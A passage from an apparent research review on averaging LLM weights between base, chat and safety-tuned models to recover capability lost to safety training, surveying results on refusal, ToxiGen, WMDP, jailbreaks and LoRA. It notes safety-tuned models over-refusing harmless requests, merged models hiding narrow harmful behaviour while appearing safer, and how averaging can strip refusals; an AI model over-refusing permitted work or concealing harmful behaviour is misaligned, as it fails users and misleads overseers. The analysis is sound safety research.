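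These experiments measure alignment by a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answers, or by a reward that combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one number. Suppose averaging improves the model's ordinary answers, which raises the reward by 0.3, but also makes it comply with some dangerous requests, which lowers the reward by 0.2. The total reward rises even though the model is less safe. A flat reward curve therefore doesn't show that the averaged model still refuses dangerous requests.

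### From the base model to the chat model

Hu and colleagues interpolated over a longer distance, from publicly released base models to their instruction-tuned versions. They used Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 1 to 27 billion weights and tested α in steps of 0.1. Their main knowledge test was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options each.

Post-training changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro by at most three points in the seven Gemma and Qwen models. Three scores rose, two fell by about half a point, and the two largest Gemma models had the clearest losses. Most of the damage on these tests was overconfidence. Calibration error rose from between 0.02 and 0.07 in the base models to between 0.33 and 0.66 in the instruct models. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the larger Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change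 in accuracy.

For the two largest Gemma models, the best averages beat the instruct models on MMLU-Pro by more than four points. Scores rose from 39.8% to 44.3% for the 12-billion-parameter model and from 47.8% to 51.9% for the 27-billion-parameter model. These averages also beat the base models by about two points, so averaging did more than restore the capability lost in post-training.

Results on the other tests were different. The table shows a selection for Gemma-3-12B. BBH is a set of reasoning puzzles, IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "write at least 400 words", and MATH here includes only the hardest competition problems. All scores are percentages except the calibration error, which is measured on MMLU-Pro.

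| α | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | GPQA | BBH | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 34.7 | 54.3 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 35.3 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 35.2 | 61.7 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.40 | 33.6 | 62.9 | 67.1 | 52.9 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 33.1 | 62.5 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 33.6 | 63.3 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

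MMLU-Pro peaks at α=0.4, where the model has gained 4.4 points on that test but lost 36 on instruction following and 17 on mathematics. Few users would accept those losses for that gain. The simple average of the five accuracy scores is 53.9 for the instruct model, 53.6 at α=0.9 and 44.0 at α=0.4.

Averaging raised the scores that post-training had lowered (MMLU-Pro and, slightly, GPQA) and lowered the scores that post-training had raised. Hu and colleagues write that their best averages "Pareto-dominate" the instruct model, which is true when the only measures are accuracy and calibration on one knowledge test. When instruction following is added as a third measure, neither the average at α=0.4 nor their suggested default of α=0.5 dominates the instruct model.

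Even the loss on MMLU-Pro may come from the test setup rather than from lost knowledge. The setup apparently uses the probabilities the model assigns to the ten options, without letting it reason in writing first. Chat models usually learn to explain before they answer, so this could put the instruct model at a disadvantage it would not have in normal use. Rerunning the test with written reasoning would show whether there is still a loss to repair. Neither study tested a specialised reasoning model, so we can't tell from these results how much averaging would reduce s1.1-32B's 31-point loss.

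### Does the benefit grow with size?

Hu and colleagues conclude that averaging becomes more effective in larger models. In Gemma, the best gain over the instruct model on MMLU-Pro was under one point at 4 billion weights, 4.4 at 12 billion and 4.1 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it was 1.3 points at 1.5 billion weights, 5.1 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 7 billion. Small models tended to gain less, but the largest model in each family gained no more than the next largest. With so few models in each family, it is hard to conclude more.

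The best value of α was also more consistent across tests in the larger Gemma models, at around 0.4 to 0.5 for MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Hu and colleagues chose each best value using the same questions on which they report scores, so some of the smaller gains may be luck. This matters little for MMLU-Pro, where neighbouring values of α give similar scores, but more for GPQA, where scores move up and down by a point or so from one value to the next.

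### One small step back

A developer who wants to keep a chat model's behaviour would probably start with a small step, such as α=0.9. The next table compares the instruct models with these averages, with the instruct model's score first in each cell.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.8 → 28.5 | 0.64 → 0.53 | 70.4 → 60.8 | 38.1 → 37.2 |
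| Gemma-3-12B | 39.8 → 41.4 | 0.53 → 0.43 | 77.1 → 76.2 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 47.8 → 49.8 | 0.48 → 0.34 | 80.6 → 77.6 | 63.1 → 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 37.8 | 0.47 → 0.27 | 58.0 → 48.2 | 37.5 → 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 → 45.0 | 0.45 → 0.28 | 71.4 → 56.8 | 49.0 → 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7 → 37.7 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 73.0 → 39.2 | 19.9 → 15.3 |

Averaging worked best on Gemma-3-27B. Besides the gains in the table, the model improved slightly on GPQA and BBH and lost only three points on instruction following. In Llama, averaging cut the instruction-following score almost in half and removed nearly all of the excess calibration error, so it undid useful effects of post-training along with harmful ones. In the two Qwen models, mathematics scores fell by more than 12 points.

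Hu and colleagues do not explain why the families differ so much, but how developers built each instruct model may matter. If a developer had already merged weights during training, the released model at α=1 would already be partly an average, and models with α slightly below 1 might be more likely to work. A fairer test would start from training runs in which the researchers control every step, as Lin and colleagues did with OpenLLaMA.

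Some of the instruction-following scores also look unreliable. Spherical and linear interpolation gave Qwen2.5-7B almost the same MMLU-Pro accuracy at α=0.6, 45.5% and 45.6%, but their IFEval scores were 53.4% and 32.7%. With linear interpolation, the IFEval score rose from 23% to 43%, fell to 27%, then rose to 50% as α increased from 0.2 to 0.5. Tiny differences in the weights may affect whether the model stops at the right point or keeps to the expected format, or the testing software may have treated the models differently. Reading the models' answers would help show which explanation is right. Qwen's IFEval score at α=0.9 is more trustworthy, because three merging methods gave scores within a point of each other.

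### Is averaging needed for calibration?

Moving Gemma-3-12B's weights halfway back to the base model's removed about half of the added calibration error, but lowered its instruction-following score by 30 points. Temperature scaling also reduces overconfidence, and it doesn't change the model's accuracy on the test. It divides all of a model's scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. For example, if two options have scores of 4 and 0, the model gives the first a probability of 98%. Dividing by two gives scores of 2 and 0, which lowers that probability to 88%. The first option still has the higher probability, so the model's answer stays the same.

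Hu and colleagues object that temperature scaling needs labelled examples for each task and cannot improve accuracy or the quality of longer answers. These objections are fair, but the researchers report no direct comparison with weight averaging. Temperature scaling could be the better choice for a developer who only wants trustworthy probabilities on multiple-choice questions, because it does not change the weights.

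Averaging can improve more than calibration. Instruct models tend to give similar answers each time a user asks an open-ended question, while base models give varied but less useful ones. Averages of the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B balanced usefulness and variety better than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give to survey questions, the best average scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruct model. Changing the probabilities of a fixed list of options cannot produce gains like these.

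### The curve has a different peak

The quadratic curves derived earlier predict that a model recovers 19% of the lost capability at α=0.9 and 36% at α=0.8. Gemma-3-12B recovered far more on MMLU-Pro. Post-training had lowered its score by 2.5 points, and averaging the weights regained 1.6 of those points (64%) at α=0.9 and 91% of the loss at α=0.8.

The reason is that one assumption was wrong. The prediction placed the highest capability at the base model, but this curve peaks at α=0.4. Moving the peak there and making the curve pass through the instruct model's score gives

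accuracy = 44.25 − 12.3·(α − 0.4)².

This formula uses only two measurements, at the peak and at the instruct model, so it can be checked against the others, including some that Hu and colleagues made beyond the instruct model, where α is greater than 1.

| α | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.3 | 42.4 |
| 0.2 | 43.8 | 43.9 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.8 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.2 | 41.4 |
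| 1.1 | 38.2 | 38.4 |
| 1.2 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| 1.5 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| 1.6 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| 1.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| 2.0 | 12.8 | 11.6 |

The formula stays within about half a point of every measurement up to α=1.6, where the score is 18 points below its peak. So for this model and test, the loss of capability follows a quadratic curve over a long distance. The fit is less exact in Gemma-3-27B, where the same method underestimates the base score by 1.6 points.

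The 64% figure is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The instruct model is 2.5 points below the base model but 4.4 points below the peak, and the step to α=0.9 regains only 36% of that larger gap. The formula gives 31%. Comparing the instruct model only with the base model understates how much it could have gained, because neither endpoint was the best model on the line.

A developer could use this quadratic shape to test fewer averages. Three points determine a quadratic curve, so testing Gemma-3-12B at α=0, 0.5 and 1 would have been enough to estimate a peak of 44.2% at α=0.39. The measured peak was 44.3% at α=0.4. This method helps to choose an average once the instruct model exists, but it does not predict the capability loss before training.

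Other abilities peak elsewhere, near α=1. Instruction following scored 76.2% at α=0.9, 77.1% at 1 and 75.4% at 1.1. Mathematics scored 55.1%, 55.8% and 55.1% at the same points. Post-training had apparently brought both abilities close to their best on this line, so any large step back would lower both scores. Even so, instruction following fell much faster than the quadratic prediction. At α=0.8 it had lost 17% of its gain, compared with a predicted 4%.

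### Going past the fine-tuned model

Extrapolation moves the weights past the aligned model, which might strengthen aligned behaviour if moving back weakens it. It uses the same formula with α above 1, so α=1.5 adds one and a half times the task vector to the original weights. Hu and colleagues tried this with Gemma-3-12B, and nothing improved. The damage was slight at α=1.1 and severe by α=1.5, where mathematics had fallen from 55.8% to 33.9% and instruction following from 77.1% to 58.8%. At α=2 the model solved 0.6% of the mathematics problems, followed 10% of the instructions and scored close to random guessing on MMLU-Pro. Calibration also worsened.

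They conclude that amplifying task vectors does not work as a way to improve a model. Their experiment supports this for one model and for a task vector that contains all of its post-training. That training had probably run until instruction following stopped improving, which leaves little to gain by going further in the same direction. A short RLHF run that stopped early has a smaller task vector, and its best point may lie beyond α=1, so a modest extrapolation could still raise the reward. By the same curves, it would also increase the capability loss, because each further step away from the peak reduces capability more than the one before.

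## Does the averaged model stay safe?

Averaging successfully fixes the capability loss only if the model still refuses harmful requests afterwards. A base model usually refuses few requests, so moving the weights back towards it may restore the lost capability but also lose the safety gains. A developer could get that result more simply by doing less safety training.

The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on capability. Hu and colleagues tested safety along the whole line from base model to chat model, but with benchmarks that probably don't measure refusal. The studies that do measure refusal mostly average other pairs of models.

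### A steep drop beside the chat model

Hu and colleagues tested their averaged versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on two safety benchmarks, ToxiGen and WMDP. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless, and a higher score counts as safer. WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge, such as facts that could help someone build a weapon, so a lower score counts as safer. The table compares Gemma's loss on ToxiGen with the loss that the quadratic curves predict.

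| α | Gemma ToxiGen | Share of gain lost | Quadratic prediction | Gemma WMDP | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 100% | 100% | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 100% | 36% | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 94% | 16% | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 74% | 9% | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 66% | 4% | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 65% | 1% | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
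| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 0% | 0% | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Post-training doubled Gemma's ToxiGen score, from 43.2 to 86.4. Moving the weights a tenth of the way back to the base model erased 28.2 points, or 65% of that gain, compared with a quadratic prediction of 1%. The same averaged model kept 98% of its instruction-following gain from post-training. Qwen lost its entire ToxiGen gain in the first step, when its score fell by almost 25 points to slightly below the base model's, and the score stayed there for the rest of the interpolation.

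Gemma's score also falls in an odd pattern, dropping 28 points between α=1 and α=0.9 but only a tenth of a point between 0.9 and 0.8. The model's answers could change abruptly at some threshold, or the software could have tested the models differently, for example by giving the instruct model the questions in a chat format and the averaged models the questions in plain text. Testing α=0.99 and α=0.999 would help distinguish these explanations. The weights approach the instruct model's as α approaches 1, so the score must approach 86.4 if every model is tested the same way.

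Hu and colleagues don't say which merging method they used for this sweep, but it was probably spherical interpolation, as in their main results. The choice could matter for Qwen2.5-7B, whose instruction-following scores sometimes depended heavily on the method.

### Recognising hateful text or writing it?

Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of "generative toxicity", meaning the hateful text that a model produces. But they also state that they ran all their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard software package, and its ToxiGen test apparently measures whether a model can identify hateful statements. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024), which used the same package, describes that task as a multiple-choice test scored by accuracy. The model writes nothing in this test, so it has no opportunity to refuse.

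Recognising hateful text and declining to write it are different skills, and *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of large models, tested them separately. In its classification test, the model labels each statement. In its generation test, the model should not continue a toxic statement. Several models had low classification accuracy largely because they refused to label the statements, so a stronger tendency to refuse lowers the classification score.

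Judging by their scores, many of the averaged models seem to have hardly been classifying. Gemma scores 43.2 or 43.3 at every step from α=0 to α=0.5, as expected of a model that gives nearly every statement the same answer. The usual test set has 940 statements, and 43.2% of that is 406. If 406 statements have one label, the other 534 have the opposite label, and a model that always answered with the second label would score 56.8%. The averaged models that score about 58 are only slightly better than that. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and counting each model's "yes" and "no" answers would confirm or refute it.

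A model can give the same answer almost every time and still be able to tell the statements apart. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. On a set of prompt injections (inputs that try to hijack a model), it almost always gave attacks a higher probability than harmless inputs. Yet it caught only half of the attacks, because the rest fell below the 50% cut-off. Averaging may have shifted Gemma's answers past a cut-off in the same way. If so, Gemma can still recognise hateful text, and adjusting the cut-off would restore much of the score.

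The ToxiGen sweep shows that a behaviour added by post-training can disappear within a tenth of the interpolation path, while instruction following hardly changes. It doesn't show that Gemma at α=0.9 writes hateful text or helps with dangerous requests. Hu and colleagues report no test of the averaged models' free-form responses to harmful requests.

### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that averaging adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and any average is "inherently at least as safe". They also write that no merged model is less safe than the base model. Their Qwen results seem to contradict this, since all nine averages score between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3.

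The gap between the averages and the base model is small enough to be chance. With 940 statements, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 1.6 points, and the largest gap is about 24 statements, or 2.6 points. Neighbouring averages also have similar weights and probably make similar mistakes, so the nine low scores are not independent evidence. The results don't establish that the averages are worse than the base model, but they also don't support the claim that none of them is worse.

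The WMDP results support the same conclusion. Gemma's averaged models score between 57.2 and 58.8, above both the base model (56.2) and the instruct model (56.4). Most of Qwen's averaged models also score higher than both of the models they combine. No averaged model scores more than 2.6 points above its base model, so Hu and colleagues are right that averaging doesn't release much hidden knowledge. The slight rise may have the same cause as the improvement on MMLU-Pro, since both benchmarks test factual knowledge.

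But a flat WMDP curve is weak evidence of safety. Post-training changed Gemma's score by only 0.2 points, so the chat model contains about as much dangerous knowledge as the base model. Whatever safety it has must come mainly from refusing to share that knowledge, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

The base model is not a reliable lower bound on safety, because the averaged model could be more useful to an attacker. Gemma's base model follows few instructions, so someone who wanted help with an attack would find it frustrating to use. The average at α=0.9 follows nearly as many instructions as the chat model. If it had also lost the chat model's refusals, it would be more useful to an attacker than either of the original models. Nobody has measured whether this happens in Gemma.

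Anyone who can download both models can already average them, so publishing the method gives attackers little help. That argument is less useful to a developer who plans to release the averaged model, because the developer needs to know whether that particular model refuses harmful requests.

### Refusal along the line

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured refusal more directly. They interpolated between the base model Llama-2-7B and its official chat version, and gave each averaged model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. They counted a request as refused if the answer contained typical refusal phrases.

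Near the chat model, the averages were about as safe as the chat model. Peng and colleagues had expected safety to change sharply there, because a little fine-tuning easily breaks a model's refusals. Both the quadratic curves and a threshold would predict this flat stretch, which is the opposite of Gemma's drop on ToxiGen. For plainly worded requests to this one model, moving the weights slightly back from the chat model seems to reduce safety very little.

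The result has two weaknesses. The flat stretch appeared when the questions came in Llama 2's own chat format, which includes a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). Peng and colleagues found that this prompt made every model they tried safer, so it may have made the averaged models safer too. Also, the base model sometimes repeated the system prompt instead of answering, and the phrase-matching detector counted this as a refusal, which inflated the measured safety near α=0.

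To compare models fairly on disguised requests, testers have to write new attacks for each model. Peng and colleagues collected jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get past the refusals of Llama 2 and Vicuna, another chat model, and found that small random changes to the weights made many of these prompts fail. An averaged model may likewise resist jailbreaks written for the original chat model simply because its weights are slightly different. It would look safer than the original until someone wrote new jailbreaks for it.

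### When the safe model comes first

Averaging does restore safety when the starting model is safe. This is the case when a developer trains a chat model that already refuses harmful requests on a new task. Such training often weakens the refusals, even if the new data are harmless. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tried to reverse this loss by averaging the models from before and after training. Here α=0 is the safe chat model and α=1 is the model trained on the task.

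The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four tasks: reasoning, medical advice, programming and software tool use. They did three LoRA runs with different random seeds for each combination of model and task. They then used an automatic classifier to judge the models' answers to harmful requests from two datasets, AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

Fine-tuning made every model tested less safe on every task. Linearly averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original weights often brought the rate of harmful answers close to its level before fine-tuning, while performance on the new task held steady or improved. Dropout and weight decay, two common regularization methods, helped only slightly. In Llama, averaging also restored most of the instruction-following ability that fine-tuning had damaged.

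Farn and colleagues chose α by performance on the new task, without looking at safety. This makes the result more convincing, because the recovered refusals did not come from tuning on the safety test. The method also worked across Qwen models from 1.5 to 7 billion weights and Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion. The safety loss did not consistently rise or fall with model size. It was greater in the smaller Qwen models, but also in the larger Gemma model. Farn and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

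Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, combined two models that had each learned something different. They call their method MergeAlign. It takes one task vector from a model with expert knowledge and another from a model with alignment training, and interpolates between them. If both vectors start from the same weights θ_s, this is ordinary averaging of the two finished models:

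θ_s + (1−α)(θ_aligned − θ_s) + α(θ_expert − θ_s) = (1−α)θ_aligned + αθ_expert.

Thakkar and colleagues report substantial gains in safety and little or no loss of expert knowledge in Llama 3 models for medicine and finance. They also applied the method to Qwen2.5 models for programming and mathematics.

Neither study shows that averaging repairs the safety tax. Both include a model that already refuses in the average, so moving the weights towards that model restores refusals. In the safety-tax case, the original model has the reasoning ability but lacks the refusals. If averaging restores whatever the original model had, it could recover reasoning while weakening the refusals that safety fine-tuning added.

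These results suggest that a developer could skip extra safety training and instead average the reasoning model with the safer model it came from. For example, averaging s1.1-32B with Qwen-32B-instruct might lower its harmful score and reduce its accuracy less than Huang and colleagues' safety training did. Farn and colleagues' evidence is only suggestive, because their models were smaller and LoRA probably changed them less than full reasoning training would.

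### A merge in which refusal survives

Refusal can also withstand averaging with a model that almost never refuses. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model. One copy learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks. The researchers then merged the copies with equal weight by four methods: linear averaging, spherical interpolation (SLERP), TIES and DARE-TIES. TIES discards small weight changes and, where the two copies change a weight in opposite directions, keeps the stronger change. DARE-TIES first drops some changes at random.

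| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses jailbreaks | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

At the halfway point, the linear average had lost 8% of the difference between its parents in refusal and 84% of the difference in grading. The quadratic curves predict a 25% loss for both, so the model lost much less in refusal than predicted and much more in grading.

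Choudhary and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that broad refusal overwrites the recognition of harm. The merged models still answered 73% to 81% of harmless requests while refusing more than 80% of jailbreaks, so they could tell the two apart reasonably well. Their four-level grading did collapse, but a model that graded at random would be right about a quarter of the time, so scores near zero suggest that the merged models often gave no usable grade. They may have refused to grade, or lost the answer format, without losing the underlying judgement.

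They attribute this to the size of the updates. The two task vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they don't cancel out. But the refusal vector is four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. Linear averaging adds half of each vector to the original weights, and half of the refusal vector is still at least twice as long as the whole grading vector. TIES favours the larger vector even more. Where the two vectors would move a weight in opposite directions, TIES chose the refusal vector's direction 73.5% of the time.

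The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. To test the explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, which cut the number of large weight changes about fortyfold. Linear averaging still did not restore grading, which scored 10.5%, and refusal fell to 58.8%, from 77.0% for the retrained refusal model alone. Only DARE-TIES recovered some grading, at 20.0%, but that model refused just 29.2% of jailbreaks.

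This run supports only half of Choudhary and colleagues' explanation, though they treat it as supporting evidence. A smaller refusal update made refusal more fragile, but it did not restore grading in three of the four merges, so the size of the refusal update can't be the only reason grading collapsed. Choudhary and colleagues suggest rescaling the two vectors to equal length before merging, which would test the explanation without also weakening the refusal model.

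*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) proposes instead that a behaviour survives a merge to the extent that the other models already share it. If so, reducing the safety tax by merging with the model from before safety training would weaken refusal, because that model shares few of the refusals. The Gemma result seems to conflict with this, since refusal survived a merge with the grading copy, which refused 0.8% of jailbreaks. But the original model behind both copies refused 28.7%, so the grading copy may have kept some of that tendency without showing it.

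In the same work, the researchers warn that a merged model can look safer than it is. When they merged a misaligned model with harmless ones, its broad, visible misbehaviour disappeared first, but the narrow harmful behaviour from its training remained. A general safety score could therefore improve even though the model still has that harmful behaviour.

### Why safety may fall suddenly

Safety can drop suddenly partly because there is a threshold between refusing and complying. How safety is arranged in the weights may also make the drop sharper in some directions than in others.

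*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in which a chat model's weights can move. The alignment direction is the difference between the chat model's weights and the base model's. The harmful direction is the change in weights that comes from fine-tuning on harmful examples. The chat model stayed safe when its weights moved far along the alignment direction, but it quickly became unsafe when they moved along the harmful one. The paper calls this safe region a *narrow safety basin*.

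They used it to protect models during later fine-tuning. Their method splits each weight update into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, then adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = task loss + λ‖perpendicular part‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, of which between none and a fifth were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning the model gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of malicious requests on average, and with the penalty it gave them to 4.1%. Accuracy on the intended task was about the same, at 83.3% and 83.8%.

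The narrow basin helps to explain why ordinary fine-tuning damages refusals so easily. However, averaging a chat model with its base model moves the weights along the alignment direction, where the basin is long. This suggests that the first steps back from α=1 should be fairly safe, and it leaves a sudden fall unexplained. Peng and colleagues did find that the first steps were fairly safe, but both studies relied heavily on Llama-2-7B, so they don't confirm each other independently.

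Methods that leave the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights may be riskier. Lin and colleagues' block-by-block averaging leaves the line because it moves some layers further back toward their original weights than others. Suppose three blocks changed equally during fine-tuning and a developer keeps 30%, 50% and 70% of their changes. The weights then move about a third as far sideways from the line as they do along it. Whether the model stays safe after such a step depends on how quickly safety declines in that direction, which nobody has measured for these mixtures.

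Layers may also depend on one another. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, one group at a time. In five of six searches, adding more of the safety-trained weights sometimes made the model refuse less. Each test set had only about 30 harmful requests, but the pattern appeared in both pairs of models. Evidently, the layers' effects on refusal don't simply add up.

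Small changes in α could cause a large loss of safety if their effects compound across layers. Suppose a warning signal starts at strength 1 and passes through five layers, each of which multiplies its strength by α, and the model refuses if the final strength is at least 0.7. At α=0.95, the final strength is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so the model refuses. At α=0.9, each layer keeps 90% of its safety training, but the final strength is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the model complies.

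In this example, moving closer to the safety-trained model always makes the averaged model safer. Zong and colleagues' results suggest that real models may not follow this pattern, although they swapped whole groups of weights instead of averaging them. If refusal can fall as α increases toward 1, a safe result at α=0.8 would not guarantee one at α=0.9, and a developer would have to test the exact average they intend to release.

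## Does movement in weight space explain or predict the loss?

How far the weights move explains little of the difference in capability loss between safety runs. In experiments on Llama and Qwen chat models, some runs moved the weights further than others but reduced mathematical ability less. KL divergence, which measures how much a model's output probabilities have changed, looks like a better predictor of forgetting, but the experiments that support this did not use safety training.

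### Four accounts of the loss

Movement in weight space is one of at least four possible explanations for the capability loss. It is suggested by the fact that averaging moves the weights back towards the original and recovers some capability.

| Account | Proposed cause of the loss | Prediction for runs that reach the same safety |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The weights end up far from where they started | The run that ends nearer loses less, whatever its data |
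| Direction | The weights move in directions that reasoning depends on | Runs that move equally far can lose very different amounts |
| Outputs | The model's answers come to differ greatly from its earlier ones | The run that changes the answers less loses less, however far the weights move |
| Data | The safety examples differ from what the model would write itself | Rewriting the same refusals in the model's own style reduces the loss |

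All four accounts could be partly true. For example, unfamiliar text might force a large change in the model's outputs, and gradient descent might make that change by moving the weights in damaging directions. A developer could compare the safety data with the model's own writing before training starts, but can measure distance and output change only once training is under way.

### Refusal training in a single direction

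Fine-tuning all the weights on refusals changes each weight matrix in many directions at once. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that most of these changes are unnecessary and that they interfere with reasoning. They measured the breadth of an update ΔW by its stable rank,

‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖₂².

A matrix acts with a certain strength, called a singular value, in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Its stable rank is the sum of the squares of these strengths divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with strengths 4 and 3 has a stable rank of 25/16, or about 1.6, and one with ten equal strengths has a stable rank of 10. After full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stable rank of the weight update was between about 40 and 100 in most layers.

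They then compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which limits the number of directions in which each weight matrix can change. They trained three DeepSeek-distilled reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on DirectRefusal, the set of terse refusals after which Huang and colleagues' model scored 31 points lower. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs. LoRA ran for ten and changed each matrix in the feed-forward layers in only one direction (rank 1). After every epoch, the researchers tested safety on 310 harmful requests and reasoning on mathematics, science and programming questions, with eight attempts at each mathematics and science question.

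The LoRA models became about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones and reasoned about as well as the original models. The 14-billion-parameter model had small losses, for example in programming, while the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes improved. Higher ranks did not improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. Training only 16 middle layers out of 48 worked almost as well as training them all, but training 16 early or late layers was noticeably worse.

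Lin and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the capability loss but also lowered the reward. However, their RLHF trained general helpfulness, which probably requires a broader change than learning to refuse.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support the result with a theorem about a simplified linear model. Let r be the LoRA rank, r_ft the rank that the new task needs, and D the stable rank of the old task's weights. If r is at least r_ft, the loss on the old task is at most about

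C · (r − r_ft) / D,

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task completely. Suppose refusal needs one direction and the LoRA rank is 8. An old ability with D = 100 then suffers at most 7% of the maximum loss, while one with D = 10 could suffer 70%. Full fine-tuning erases the old task entirely in this model. That result depends on training until nothing more can improve, which five epochs on real data don't do, and the theorem also assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular input directions.

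The theorem implies that LoRA should protect complex abilities best. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, and LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and instruction following. They suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning, with a lower D. But they did not measure D for either ability, and this model was also much smaller than the others.

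The experiments show that the kind of update matters, but without reported distances, they don't separate the effect of the update's direction from that of its distance. The LoRA runs might have preserved reasoning just by moving the weights less.

### Moving further and losing less

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) did measure distance in weight space. Mou, Zhou and colleagues trained chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, either changing all the weights or using LoRA. They also tried adding 12,000 general examples to the safety data, and replacing supervised fine-tuning with DPO. The second column below gives the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded.

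| Model and training | Attacks that succeed | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| All weights, safety and general data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| All weights, DPO on safety data | 15.95 | 69.98 | 66.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
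| All weights, safety and general data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| All weights, DPO on safety data | 6.45 | 11.83 | 45.8 |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did in most layers. Yet in Llama, where both methods stopped nearly all the attacks, full fine-tuning lowered the MATH-500 score by 13 points and LoRA lowered it by 0.2. If distance determined the loss, LoRA should have lowered the score more. Adding general data also moved the weights further and reduced the loss, though those models were less safe.

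DPO fits the distance account better in one respect, because it moved the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning and lowered mathematics scores less. But it also cut Llama's MMLU score from 54 to 12. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 12% means the model often failed to give a usable answer, and Mou and colleagues found that these models frequently refused harmless requests. Part of the loss that the four accounts try to explain may therefore come from models refusing ordinary questions rather than from lost knowledge.

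Xue and Mirzasoleiman found the same problem in programming tests. The standard testing software began each answer with a phrase introducing the code. This led fully fine-tuned models to write programs when they would otherwise often have refused, and it made reasoning models skip their reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect this explains the strange HumanEval scores Jiang and colleagues reported, and they removed the phrase from their own tests.

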